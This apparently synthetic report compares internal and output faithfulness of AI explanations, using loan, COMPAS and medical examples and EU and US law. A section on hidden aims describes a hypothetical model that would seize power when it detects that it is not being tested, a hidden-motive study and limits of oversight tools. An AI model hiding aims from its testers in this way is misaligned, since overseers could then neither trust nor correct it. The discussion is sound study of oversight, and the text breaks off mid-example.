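# Faithfulness and usefulness in AI explanations: must a display reflect a model's internal computation, or only its output?

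## What an explanation can be faithful to

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning concerned with explaining why a model produced a given output. Its products now appear in ordinary software as transparency interfaces, which are displays or controls meant to show people why a model behaves as it does or to let them change its behavior. A US lender that rejects a loan application must give the applicant its principal reasons, and if a model scored the application, those reasons are in effect an explanation of the model. Many chatbots show a chain of thought, in full or in summary. A few research prototypes add a panel beside the conversation that shows the age or education the chatbot has inferred for its user and lets the user correct it.

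Each of these displays could be true in more than one way. The reasons on the loan notice might be the factors that the lender's model scored, or they might only correlate with its decisions. A chain of thought might be the reasoning that produced the answer, or a reasonable derivation that the model didn't use to reach it. The panel might show a value that affects the replies, or one that is present in the model but never used. On one view, a display gives transparency only if it reports the computation that produced the output. On the other, people who want to check, predict, contest or change an output need a display that is faithful to the output, whatever computation produced it.

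A neural network processes an input in layers, and its activations are the lists of numbers it computes, one list per layer. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as the user's age, from activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but does not show whether the model uses it. Steering means adding a vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour. A chain of thought is the working that a model writes out before its final answer. It is output, but the model also processes it as input while writing the rest, so it can be part of the computation too.

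### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

An explanation has internal faithfulness if it correctly describes the computation that produced the model's output. It has output faithfulness if it correctly describes what the model outputs for a given input and related ones, without making any claim about how the model computes those outputs.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw nearly the same distinction. (Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms that a network has learned.) They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps match the model's as well. Suppose an explanation E is a step-by-step algorithm that yields values sᵢ for each layer i, where the model M has activations xᵢ. Then E is explanatorily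 faithful to M, over a distribution of inputs D, to the extent that sᵢ closely matches xᵢ for inputs from D. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), who adopt this definition in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, stress that this kind of faithfulness comes in degrees and is relative to a set of inputs.

Displays that the public sees, such as a four-line loan notice, almost never give values for every layer. For these everyday displays, internal faithfulness can only mean that whatever the display conveys about the computation is true. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) sensibly says that leaving out computational steps or secondary factors makes an explanation less complete, but no less faithful so long as what remains is true.

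Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a person, whether or not it is true of the model. The usual reference for the contrast with faithfulness is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process, and so means faithfulness to the internal computation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because it could have legal consequences. They also conclude that human ratings should not be used to test faithfulness, since anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

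The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness is pressing for language models because they are good at writing fluent justifications. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) describes their self-explanations, meaning a model's own written accounts of why it gave an answer, as plausible by default, and suggests that training on human feedback may work against faithfulness. Plausibility and faithfulness can also diverge in image classifiers. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested training methods meant to stop a classifier from relying on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label without being the intended evidence. Some of the methods made explanations more plausible, but they improved fidelity less consistently, and one method made the classifier more robust to the shortcut while lowering the fidelity of its explanations. Those experiments measured fidelity by how the classifier's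 outputs responded to altered images, so they show that plausibility can differ from faithfulness to the output, but they don't test faithfulness to the internal computation.

Usefulness is how much an explanation improves a stated task, such as accepting or rejecting an answer, predicting behaviour or finding a fault. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful, as in a fictional case from Jacovi and Goldberg. A system explains its answers with a heat-map, which colours the input words by their supposed importance. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking maps and therefore accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, yet every map misrepresents what affected the model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that user performance is no evidence of faithfulness. Arguably,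 the users benefit from a disguised signal of correctness, and a plain green or red light would have helped them as much without giving them false information.

### One word for several properties

Researchers do not use "faithfulness" consistently. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed the field's mathematical definitions and found that papers use one term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. Their own account shows a similar inconsistency. They introduce faithfulness, or fidelity, as the capacity to capture the model's true decision-making process, but many of the formulas they collect make no reference to that process and instead compare the model's outputs with those the explanation predicts, or track how the output changes when someone alters the input.

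Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) already used "faithful" in the output sense in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced the widely used method LIME. They called an explanation "locally faithful" if it corresponds to how the model behaves near the input in question, and they deliberately treated the model as a black box. The output sense prevails even in part of the research that does examine a model's internals. A circuit is a subgraph of a network that researchers propose as the part responsible for some behaviour, and Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) report in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that its "faithfulness" is the degree to which it replicates the full model's performance. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) objects to a similar usage in work on written explanations, because existing tests look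 only at what the model outputs and so check whether it is consistent with itself. Some writers on chatbot errors use "faithfulness" to mean that an answer doesn't depart from what the user supplied, which has nothing to do with explanation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns against confusing this with faithful reasoning.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, explain part of this disagreement. They study explanations that score or select input features, and argue that the demand to "be accurate about the model's behaviour" is underspecified. If a notice names income as the reason for a decision, it could mean that the decision would have changed without that income, or that the income alone was enough to secure it. Either claim can be true of a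 model when the other is false. They propose choosing between such claims according to how the explanation will be used. This seems right, but all the criteria they compare test an explanation against the model's responses to inputs. On their account, whether an explanation must instead match the internal computation is a dispute about the standard of accuracy itself, and choosing among their criteria does not resolve it.

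From here on, this report uses "internal faithfulness" or "output faithfulness" wherever the difference matters, and "fidelity" only where a source uses that word for its own measure.

### This output, related outputs and the right answer

Someone who calls an explanation accurate may mean that it matches the model's output for a particular input, that it matches what the model would output for related inputs, or that it gives reason to think the answer is correct.

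An explanation can easily match a single output. For example, "The model approves everyone" fits any one approval. SHAP, a popular method that divides an output into contributions from each input feature, requires this kind of match, among other things. As Subhash and colleagues describe it, the value the explanation gives for an input must equal the model's output for that input.

A stricter standard requires an explanation to match the model's outputs on related inputs too. LIME generates altered copies z of the input and weights each by its closeness π(z) to the original. It then looks for a model g, simple enough to read, that keeps the sum of π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² small, where f is the model being explained. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applies the same idea to written explanations, holding that a faithful one should help an observer predict how the model will behave on related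 inputs. This property is called simulatability. A tool can also run the model again on an edited input instead of predicting the result. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) calls such tools inherently faithful, since a statement like "with this change the decision flips" is true if the model's decision did flip, though this guarantees nothing about other edits.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, separate the link between explanation and model from the link between model and world. Faithfulness concerns only the first link, while correctness concerns the second, so an explanation can describe with perfect accuracy how a model arrived at a wrong answer. Verifiability, the extent to which an explanation lets a person check that the answer is right, helps with correctness. For example, a proof that a reader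 can follow line by line is verifiable even if the model found its answer in some other way.

### Two loan models

An invented example shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. A lender has two models. The income model approves applicants whose income exceeds their debt by at least $20,000. The postcode model approves anyone whose postcode is on a list. The past applicants who met the $20,000 margin were exactly those from listed postcodes, so both models give the same decision for every past applicant. The lender explains approvals by either model with "income exceeded debt by enough" and refusals with "income did not exceed debt by enough".

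| Applicant | Income | Debt | Postcode | Decision the explanation predicts | Income model | Postcode model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past | $60,000 | $15,000 | listed | approve | approve | approve |
| Past | $30,000 | $25,000 | not listed | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| New | $70,000 | $10,000 | not listed | approve | approve | refuse |
| New | $28,000 | $24,000 | listed | refuse | refuse | approve |

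For past applicants, the explanation is faithful to the outputs of both models. As an account of what the model did, it is internally faithful to the income model but was false of the postcode model from the start. This shows in the outputs only when an applicant's postcode and finances diverge, so the value of output faithfulness depends heavily on which inputs count as related. An auditor who replays old applications will find nothing wrong. Changing the postcode while keeping the finances fixed would expose the postcode model immediately, without any need to look inside it, but the auditor has to think of that test.

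Another model could make the same decision as the income model on every possible application by looking up each pair of income and debt in an enormous table. The explanation would predict all of this model's decisions correctly, but it would be wrong about the computation, because the model never compares income with debt. An applicant would have little reason to care about this error, but it would matter to an engineer who wants to raise the margin to $25,000, because the table contains no margin to edit.

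The table model is also a counterexample to the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature relies on this assumption, and they left its merits for later discussion. One corollary is that an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. By that rule, a method that correctly reported a comparison for the income model and a lookup for the table model would be unfaithful.

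Real interpretability tools can also match a model's output while computing it differently. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note that he presents as preliminary, Olah (2025) compares this problem to sorting algorithms, which reach the same result by different routes. He studies transcoders, simplified stand-ins that researchers train to imitate a network's components and make its computation readable. He took a small model that computes absolute values, repeated one data point in the transcoder's training data, and found that the transcoder had memorised that point, although the original model gave it no special treatment. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related failure in another toy model, where the tool rewrote a circuit of several successive steps as a sum of single steps and still matched the behaviour. These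 toy examples show that the failure is possible but provide little evidence of how common it is in large models.

None of this shows whether the loans were good ones. The income model may approve someone who defaults, and its explanation will be just as accurate. Even if the postcode model predicts repayment fairly well, an internally faithful explanation that reveals its use of postcodes would not show that living in a certain place makes people repay. Oh and Jin argue more generally that a reliable scientific model and a faithful explanation of it do not together show that the world works as the model does.

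In the US, *Comment for 1002.9*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer credit, requires that the reasons for a refusal "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose the actual reason, for instance "age of automobile", even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant, but it need not explain how or why the factor counted against them. According to Shanklin and colleagues, these requirements remained in force after the CFPB withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025 and after the underlying regulation changed in 2026. A lender that used the postcode model and blamed the applicant's finances would be in breach, however well that reason fitted its past decisions. A lender that used the table model could probably send the same notice lawfully, because the table uses income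 and debt.

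## The case for faithfulness to the internal computation

Gauderis and colleagues state the internal view in its most general form: explaining a model's behaviour requires examining its internal mechanisms, not just its inputs and outputs. They argue that an account based on behaviour alone describes what a model does but not how, so it can give the same explanation for two components that work differently. The income model and the lookup table in the loan example would get the same explanation. Nobody disputes that an output-level account leaves out the mechanism, but that doesn't show that anyone needs it, and Gauderis and colleagues accept that the quality of an explanation depends on the goals of the person using it. The case for internal faithfulness therefore rests on what people need explanations for. Its defenders have four main arguments, about misplaced trust, new cases, hidden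 aims and the reasons that decision-makers owe to the people they decide about.

### Misplaced trust

The standard example is Jacovi and Goldberg's judge, who takes a plausible account of a reoffending prediction for the model's own reasoning. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. A person who sees a reason beside a model's output will take it for the model's reason.
2. She will rely on the output more if the reason seems good.
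3. If the reason is plausible but isn't the model's, its quality is no evidence about how the model reached the output, so she will rely on the output more than she should.
4. Therefore she would be better off with no reason at all, and a display should show only the reasons that the model used.

The first two premises are claims about psychology, and Jacovi and Goldberg cite evidence that even experts trust explanations too readily. The third premise doesn't hold in every case, because people can check some reasons without knowing where they came from. A reader who can follow a proof doesn't need to know how the model found it. But a judge can't check a prediction about a defendant's future this way, so she has to rely mostly on how the model arrived at it.

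Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, criticizes the common practice of training a second, simpler model to imitate a black box and presenting the imitation as an explanation. She argues that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it matched the original perfectly, it would equal the original, and the original would be unnecessary. If the explanation agrees with the original in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and if nobody can tell which cases those are, nobody can trust a particular explanation or, by extension, the original model.

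The claim that explanations must be wrong holds only for explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. The notice "the model counted your debt against you" leaves out nearly everything about the model and can still be true. The 90% argument seems stronger. An engineer looking for general trends might accept a tool that is right nine times in ten, but a defendant needs it to be right about their own case.

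Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use in parole and bail decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores. The linear model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, so ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. An explanation that attributes a prediction to the defendant's race could therefore match COMPAS's predictions well and still misdescribe its computation.

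I don't think this example counts against output faithfulness as much as Rudin suggests.

If COMPAS ignores race, then changing a defendant's race on the form, while leaving age and record alone, would not change the score, and the racial explanation would fail as a description of the outputs too. As with the postcode model, the problem is that the explanation was tested only on people in whom the two factors go together. Outsiders can't easily test a proprietary program by changing race alone, though. Rudin's case is more directly supported by the fact that COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current charge is, which leaves judges to combine the charge with the score themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who assumes that the score already reflects the charge may give the charge too little weight.

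Rudin's remedy is to use models that people can read, at least for high-stakes decisions. A model that predicts reoffending with three if-then rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin claims that simple models often do as well as complex ones where the data consist of meaningful, structured features. Nobody has a comparably simple substitute for a chatbot, so there the choice is between a partial explanation and none. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that claims that a model is "inherently interpretable" need testing. Researchers treated attention weights, which set how much a language model draws on each word of its input, as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness.

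*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, an Oxford research agenda by Barez, applies the argument to medicine. A general practitioner enters a patient's symptoms into a diagnostic system, doubts the condition it suggests and asks, "Why do you think that?" Barez warns that a current system might rationalise its answer after the fact, offer a generic confidence score or repeat its conclusion in other words. The system he proposes would report which internal features were active and which associations led to the output, translated into medical terms. In one example, it reports that the model linked the patient's fatigue to iron deficiency, which is common at that age. The doctor knows the assumption fails for this patient's group and says so, and the system then permanently edits the model.

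In Barez's other example, a patient with a cough and shortness of breath has just taken a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. The system shows strong activation of features for lung infection and none for air travel or jet lag. Barez considers jet lag more probable and would steer the model toward that diagnosis. This is poor medicine, because jet lag doesn't cause breathlessness, and breathlessness after a long flight is a warning sign of a blood clot in the lungs. The example still illustrates the argument, because a doctor who learns that the model ignored the flight can think of the clot herself, whereas a fluent justification of "lung infection" might never mention the flight. It also shows the danger of letting one expert's correction change a model for all later patients.

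The agenda is a proposal, so no results yet show that doctors would catch more errors this way. Barez would also judge explanations by whether they help experts catch errors, which is a test of usefulness. An explanation could pass that test without being internally faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's fictional heat-map did.

An internally faithful explanation can also mislead. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examine text classifiers in which a selector picks out some words of the input and a predictor sees only those words. Researchers usually count the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor uses nothing else. But the selector may already have determined the answer and encoded it in the position or number of the words it picks. To test whether this was possible in practice, Jacovi and Goldberg trained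 another classifier to predict a model's decision from the positions of the selected words, without the words themselves. It scored 69 for one model of film reviews, against 50 for guessing, and between 35 and 42 for models that sorted news into four classes, against 25 for guessing.

These results show that nothing prevented the predictors from using such signals, but they don't prove that the predictors did. If they did, a reader who took the highlighted words as the reasons for the decision would be wrong, even though those words were the predictor's only input. So an accurate report of the computation protects the judge only if it also means what she thinks it means.

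### New cases

Two mechanisms can give the same output on every known case and different outputs on a new one, as the income and postcode models did. People who rely on a model mostly care about new cases. They can't learn which mechanism the model has from an account that fits only the known outputs, so, on this argument, they need an account of the mechanism. Gauderis and colleagues distinguish explaining why a model made a particular decision from explaining how it solves a general class of problems, and they look to internal mechanisms to explain how a model generalises.

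Suppose developers train a classifier to detect pneumonia, but all their x-rays of pneumonia come from one hospital and all their other x-rays come from another. The classifier may learn to recognise the hospital instead of pneumonia. Its outputs on the available x-rays can't show which it learned, and someone might have to move sick patients between hospitals to collect x-rays that would distinguish the two.

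Researchers trained a classifier to distinguish biographies of professors from those of nurses, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, and it learned to classify by gender. They then used a technique called SHIFT to identify the concepts the classifier relied on and remove those unrelated to profession. The resulting classifier was accurate about profession, although the researchers never used a biography of a male nurse or a female professor. This is good evidence that information about a model's internals can replace missing data, at least when the model relies on a shortcut that people easily recognise as irrelevant once they see it.

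The argument is weaker where a separating input is easy to construct. An auditor can expose the postcode model by editing one field. Internal faithfulness also doesn't guarantee anything about new cases. Under the definition Gauderis and colleagues adopt, an explanation is faithful over a given set of inputs, so its steps could match the model's on every past loan application and differ on the next if the network processes unusual applications differently. They suggest choosing the set to suit the purpose, and including deliberate interventions where the explanation has to get cause and effect right. But somebody has to think of the right interventions, which is much the same difficulty the auditor faced.

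### Aims that the outputs don't reveal

A property of a model is behavioural if people can establish it by giving the model inputs and observing its outputs. Whether a chatbot follows instructions, flatters its users or makes a certain mistake is behavioural, but which training data taught it to follow instructions is not. The argument about hidden aims is that some safety questions concern non-behavioural properties, and that two models can differ in such a property while giving the same outputs on every input testers can devise, in which case no account of those outputs could distinguish the models.

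The usual illustration is a pair of models that behave equally well in every test, though one of them would stop behaving well if it had a real opportunity to seize power. Testers can stage such opportunities, but that model might detect the staging, or wait for evidence that testers can't fake, such as the factors of a number that nobody yet knows how to factor. The two models should still differ internally. The power-seeking model's activations would represent whether it was in a test, and changing that representation would change its behavior.

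To practise on a much milder case, researchers trained a model to show odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes and naming Python variables in a style that Python programmers avoid. The habits look unrelated, but the researchers had trained the model to believe that reward models, which score outputs during training, are biased in favour of all of them. Internal tools revealed that the concept of reward-model bias was active when the model showed the habits, and that it affected the output. Some behavioural techniques also worked well, so the exercise shows that internal tools can find a hidden motive, but not that they are necessary for finding one.

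The argument rests on a worry about how a model will behave on inputs that nobody can produce in advance, or in cases where nobody can recognise the bad behaviour. It doesn't require anyone to care about a model's internals for their own sake. Most people would presumably choose an AI doctor that was 99% accurate over one that was 95% accurate but fully interpretable. Where people can easily elicit and recognise bad behaviour, as with flattery, ordinary training on examples will probably work better than internal tools. The argument therefore supports internal faithfulness for a fairly narrow class of oversight questions and has little bearing on a loan notice.

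The boundary between the two kinds of property also isn't sharp. Asking a model the same question in many ways may give evidence of whether it believes its answer. The argument depends on the stronger assumption that a capable model could keep its answers consistent under all such questioning. This is plausible for some future systems but hard to establish for any particular one.

### Reasons that lenders owe

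A lender that refuses someone credit owes that person its reasons. A factor that played no part in the decision is not one of those reasons, however well it fits the result, so the lender must report what its model used. Unlike the other arguments, this one doesn't depend on the explanation being useful, because a lender that gives a false reason wrongs the applicant even if knowing the true one would not have changed what she did.

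US law has contained a duty of this kind since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. The CFPB comment that requires lenders to disclose their actual reasons interprets Regulation B, which implements the Act. It also forbids them to leave out any factor that was a principal reason. Shanklin and colleagues identify two purposes behind the duty. One is to discourage discrimination, which would fail if a lender could cite an innocuous reason when the real ground was a protected characteristic. The other is to show applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve their position or correct a mistake in their records. Such mistakes could be common. Rudin points out that if people mistype 1% of the entries in a form with 130 items, more than half of all forms will contain an error. (If the errors are independent, the share is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.)

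The duty survived the 2026 change to Regulation B. Under Appendix C, in the copy that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026, creditors still do not meet this duty by ticking reasons on a sample form if those reasons are not the factors they actually used.

The duty requires less internal faithfulness than its wording suggests, though. The official interpretation lets lenders choose the reasons in more than one way. A lender may, for example, name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score, or below the average of all applicants. This suits a scorecard, which computes its result by adding up points for each factor, but a neural network has no such points. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a substitute, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. Their procedure starts from an approved reference profile,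 switches its factors one by one to the refused applicant's values, and averages the effect of each switch on the model's score over every possible order. The result summarises how the model's outputs respond to altered applications, but lenders would use it to meet a duty about the factors the model used.

Shanklin and colleagues show how this procedure could fail an applicant. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to her risk score, while neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons names the late payments and the inquiries. If the record of her credit use were wrong, correcting it would lower her score by 4, but the notice gives her no reason to check it. All four factors counted against her, so even perfect knowledge of the computation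 would not settle which ones the notice should name.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has set a standard that sounds closer to internal faithfulness. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The explanation must also be concise, intelligible and easily accessible, according to a passage of the judgment that datenschutz notizen quotes.

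For that reason, the Court held that handing over the algorithm alone would not be enough. It suggested that the company could tell the customer how much different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes outputs. The word "actually" still means that the company can't satisfy the ruling by describing a procedure it didn't apply. If the company claims trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. An official may therefore receive a fuller account of the computation than the customer does.

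*Article 86* of the EU AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in certain decisions and of the decisions' main elements. People can claim this right from the organisation using the system if the decision significantly affects them and the system's use is on the Act's high-risk list. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, notes that the list includes credit scoring.

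It is unclear when people can first rely on this right. The Act originally set the date as August 2, 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that took effect in July 2026 postponed the main rules for listed high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and kept the original date for provisions it did not postpone. Article 86 is not in the postponed chapter, which suggests that it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk. The amending regulation does not amend the GDPR, so the right in the Dun & Bradstreet case is unchanged. Whatever the date, Article 86 concerns the system's role in a decision, and a lender could probably describe that role without describing the steps inside the model.

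### Readable accounts leave things out

A complete account of a large network's computation would contain too many arithmetical operations for anyone to read, so every usable account simplifies. Jacovi and Goldberg infer that any such account will depart from the model's reasoning on some inputs. If a display gives transparency only when it is faithful to the computation, it may seem that no usable display can give transparency.

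They reply that faithfulness comes in degrees. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and think it unproductive to keep finding counterexamples to each method. They propose asking instead whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model and task, a region of inputs, or even a single input. Gauderis and colleagues give this idea a mathematical form. Let f be a component of the model, and let r(f) be what someone could reconstruct of that component from its explanation alone. The explanation is acceptable if d(f, r(f)) ≤ ε for every component it explains, where d measures the difference between the two and ε is a tolerance the user sets. The best explanation is the shortest one that meets this condition. Describing a component as "a mathematical function" would be short and true, but it fails because nobody could reconstruct the component from it.

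This answers the objection that internal faithfulness is impossible, but it makes the standard depend partly on usefulness, because only an explanation's purpose can determine how large ε may be. A small error in every component also doesn't ensure a small error overall, because errors can grow as they pass from layer to layer. Rudin's 90% argument applies here too. If an explanation is mostly faithful but doesn't show where it fails, the judge can't tell whether it fails in her case. To help her, a tool would have to estimate how faithful its explanation of this particular decision is.

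A simplification may also be true but leave out too much. Rudin shows two heat-maps of one image, and the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as that for "transverse flute". Both maps may correctly show which parts of the image the network used, but neither explains why it labelled the image a husky.

### Internal tools make mistakes too

The argument about hidden aims often leads to a stronger claim, that reading a model's internals is a realistic way, or even the only way, to detect deception reliably. Proponents argue that a deceptive model can say whatever its overseers want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its own computation. Interpretability researchers have objected that this applies a stricter standard to output tests than to internal tools. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts overlap, and even the best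 tools for separating them introduce errors. Deception may therefore be present even when a tool finds no sign of it.

Output tests can also do much more than ask a model about its intentions. Overseers can have another model read the first model's chain of thought for suspicious plans, or edit that chain of thought so that the model continues as if it had concluded it was not being tested. They can also ask the same question of many copies that cannot coordinate, and compare the answers. Without a substantial research breakthrough, neither these methods nor internal tools look likely to give near-certainty about a system far more capable than its overseers.

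This defeats the bolder claim but not the original argument. If some questions about a model can't be answered from its outputs, a fallible internal tool may still be the best way to investigate them. Such a tool can also supplement output tests if it fails in different cases. Suppose output tests miss 20% of deceptive models and an internal monitor misses 30%. If the misses are independent, only 6% of deceptive models escape both. If the monitor also misses every deceptive model that passes the output tests, it adds nothing, and 20% still escape.

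The objection is stronger against displays. An overseer who sees a panel presented as showing a model's real aims, without knowing how often the panel is wrong, is in much the same position as Jacovi and Goldberg's judge. She may trust the panel more than a written justification because it comes from inside the model, and if the panel is wrong, that extra trust will make her mistake worse.

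## The case for faithfulness to the output alone

The strongest version of the output view starts from what most people want from an explanation. A student wants to know whether an answer is right, and a refused loan applicant wants to know what would have to change for the loan to be approved. These purposes are more modest than that of an overseer who suspects a model of hidden aims and wants to know what it would do in situations that nobody can test. The view holds that an explanation can fully serve each of these modest purposes without describing the computation, and that learning how the model works inside would then add nothing for that purpose.

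### Checking an answer

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for 5! (five factorial). *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* uses this case to show that an internally faithful explanation can be useless. The model may have memorised the answer, or reached it by a method that no person would use, and an accurate report of either would not help the student learn. The line 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 would help, whether or not the model calculated the answer that way.

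The correct expansion of 5! helps because it is verifiable, meaning that a student who knows the definition can check every step. The paper presents the example as a case where plausibility matters more than faithfulness, but plausibility can't be why it helps, since 5! = 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 might look equally convincing to a student who has never met factorials.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, generalize this to decisions in which an AI system makes a recommendation and a person has the final say. They argue that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation, and that its faithfulness is largely irrelevant. By "help" they mean that the person and the system together do better than either would alone, which they call complementary performance. An improvement in the person's accuracy is not enough, since she could improve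 by deferring to a better system.

In their main example, a system answers whether a maze has a path from entrance to exit. If it only answers "yes", a person must either trust it or solve the maze herself. If it also draws the path, she can trace the line and catch any place where it runs through a wall, though a faulty path doesn't show that the maze has no valid one. How the system found the path makes no difference to this check. NP-complete problems have a similar gap between solving and checking, since nobody knows a fast general way to solve them but a proposed solution is quick to check.

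Such checks can make even a poor system useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies 80% of images correctly and a system that gets only 10% right. If she can always tell when the system is right, she can accept those answers and classify the rest herself. Her expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, assuming she is also 80% accurate on the images the system gets wrong.

Whether an explanation lets a person check an answer also depends on the question. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to the recommended exit shows nothing about the other two. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest path to every exit would solve this. That seems doubtful, because a person could compare the three paths but would still have to trust that each was the shortest one to its exit.

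A faithful explanation may not help a reader check the output. Fok and Weld describe a film review that praises the special effects and the theme but concludes that the film was terrible. A system labels the review positive and highlights the praise. The highlights may show exactly which words led to the label, but they don't show that the label is wrong. To find that out, the reader has to read the whole review, which she could have done without the system.

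Fok and Weld accept that an account of a model's reasons can sometimes expose bad reasoning, but they think this rarely improves decisions. A defender of the internal view might cite the doctor who learns that a model ignored her patient's flight. Fok and Weld agree that a doctor should worry if a system diagnoses lung cancer and highlights an artefact outside the lung. In their view, though, a system often errs for a reason that looks credible, so nothing alerts the doctor. It may also be right for a bad reason, in which case she may reject a correct diagnosis. Even if she doesn't, she has to work out the answer from scratch.

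They support the rule with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. They judge that the explanation let people verify the answer in five of these, one on maze solving and four on kinds of question answering. In all five, the person and the system together outperformed either alone. In the other 24, the explanation did not allow verification. Twenty-one of these showed no such gain. The other three did, but the gain also appeared when people saw only the recommendation and a confidence score.

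The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known. The five successes also came from tasks whose answers people can trace or look up, so we can't use the table to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the task. The table also doesn't compare faithful explanations with unfaithful ones. The closest evidence comes from two studies they cite, which found no significant difference between the decisions people made with models that are readable by design and those they made with black boxes that had explanations added afterwards.

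The rule offers little to Jacovi and Goldberg's judge, who has no way to check the prediction. Four of the 29 results concern reoffending or pretrial detention, and none of the four showed complementary performance. A defender of the output view therefore can't promise the judge a better explanation, but can doubt that an internally faithful one would improve her decisions. These results only partly support that doubt, because the explanations in those experiments scored the importance of input features and may not have been internally faithful.

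### Contesting or changing a decision

An applicant refused a loan usually can't verify that the refusal was right, because nobody knows whether she would have repaid. She may still be able to use a counterfactual explanation, such as "With $5,000 more income you would have been accepted." *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) argues that people affected by automated decisions should receive such explanations. It holds that they don't need an account of the system's internal logic to understand a decision, find grounds for contesting it, or learn what they could change to get a different result next time.

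A counterfactual explanation, as they define it, states that the system returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a different score if those variables had taken other specified values and all the rest had stayed the same. Many such statements are true of any decision. Learning that an income of $1 million would have been enough would not help the applicant much, so the method looks for the smallest change that would produce the different score.

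Let x be the applicant's data, f the model, y′ the score she needs, and d(x, x′) the distance between her data and an altered version x′. The method searches for the x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalises an x′ that misses the target score, and the second penalises one that is far from the applicant's real data. The search repeats with larger and larger values of λ, which give more weight to the first term, until the score is close enough to the target. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

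d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where xₖ is the applicant's value for feature k. MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much people differ on that feature: it is the median distance of their values from the feature's own median. Dividing by it makes a change count for less if the feature varies widely.

Suppose the income model from the loan example uses the margin of income over debt as its score, and that this margin must reach $20,000. An applicant with an income of $60,000 and a debt of $45,000 has a margin of $15,000, so she needs $5,000 more. Suppose also that the MAD is $10,000 for income and $4,000 for debt.

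| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| Income up by $5,000 | 5,000/10,000 = 0.5 |
| Debt down by $5,000 | 5,000/4,000 = 1.25 |
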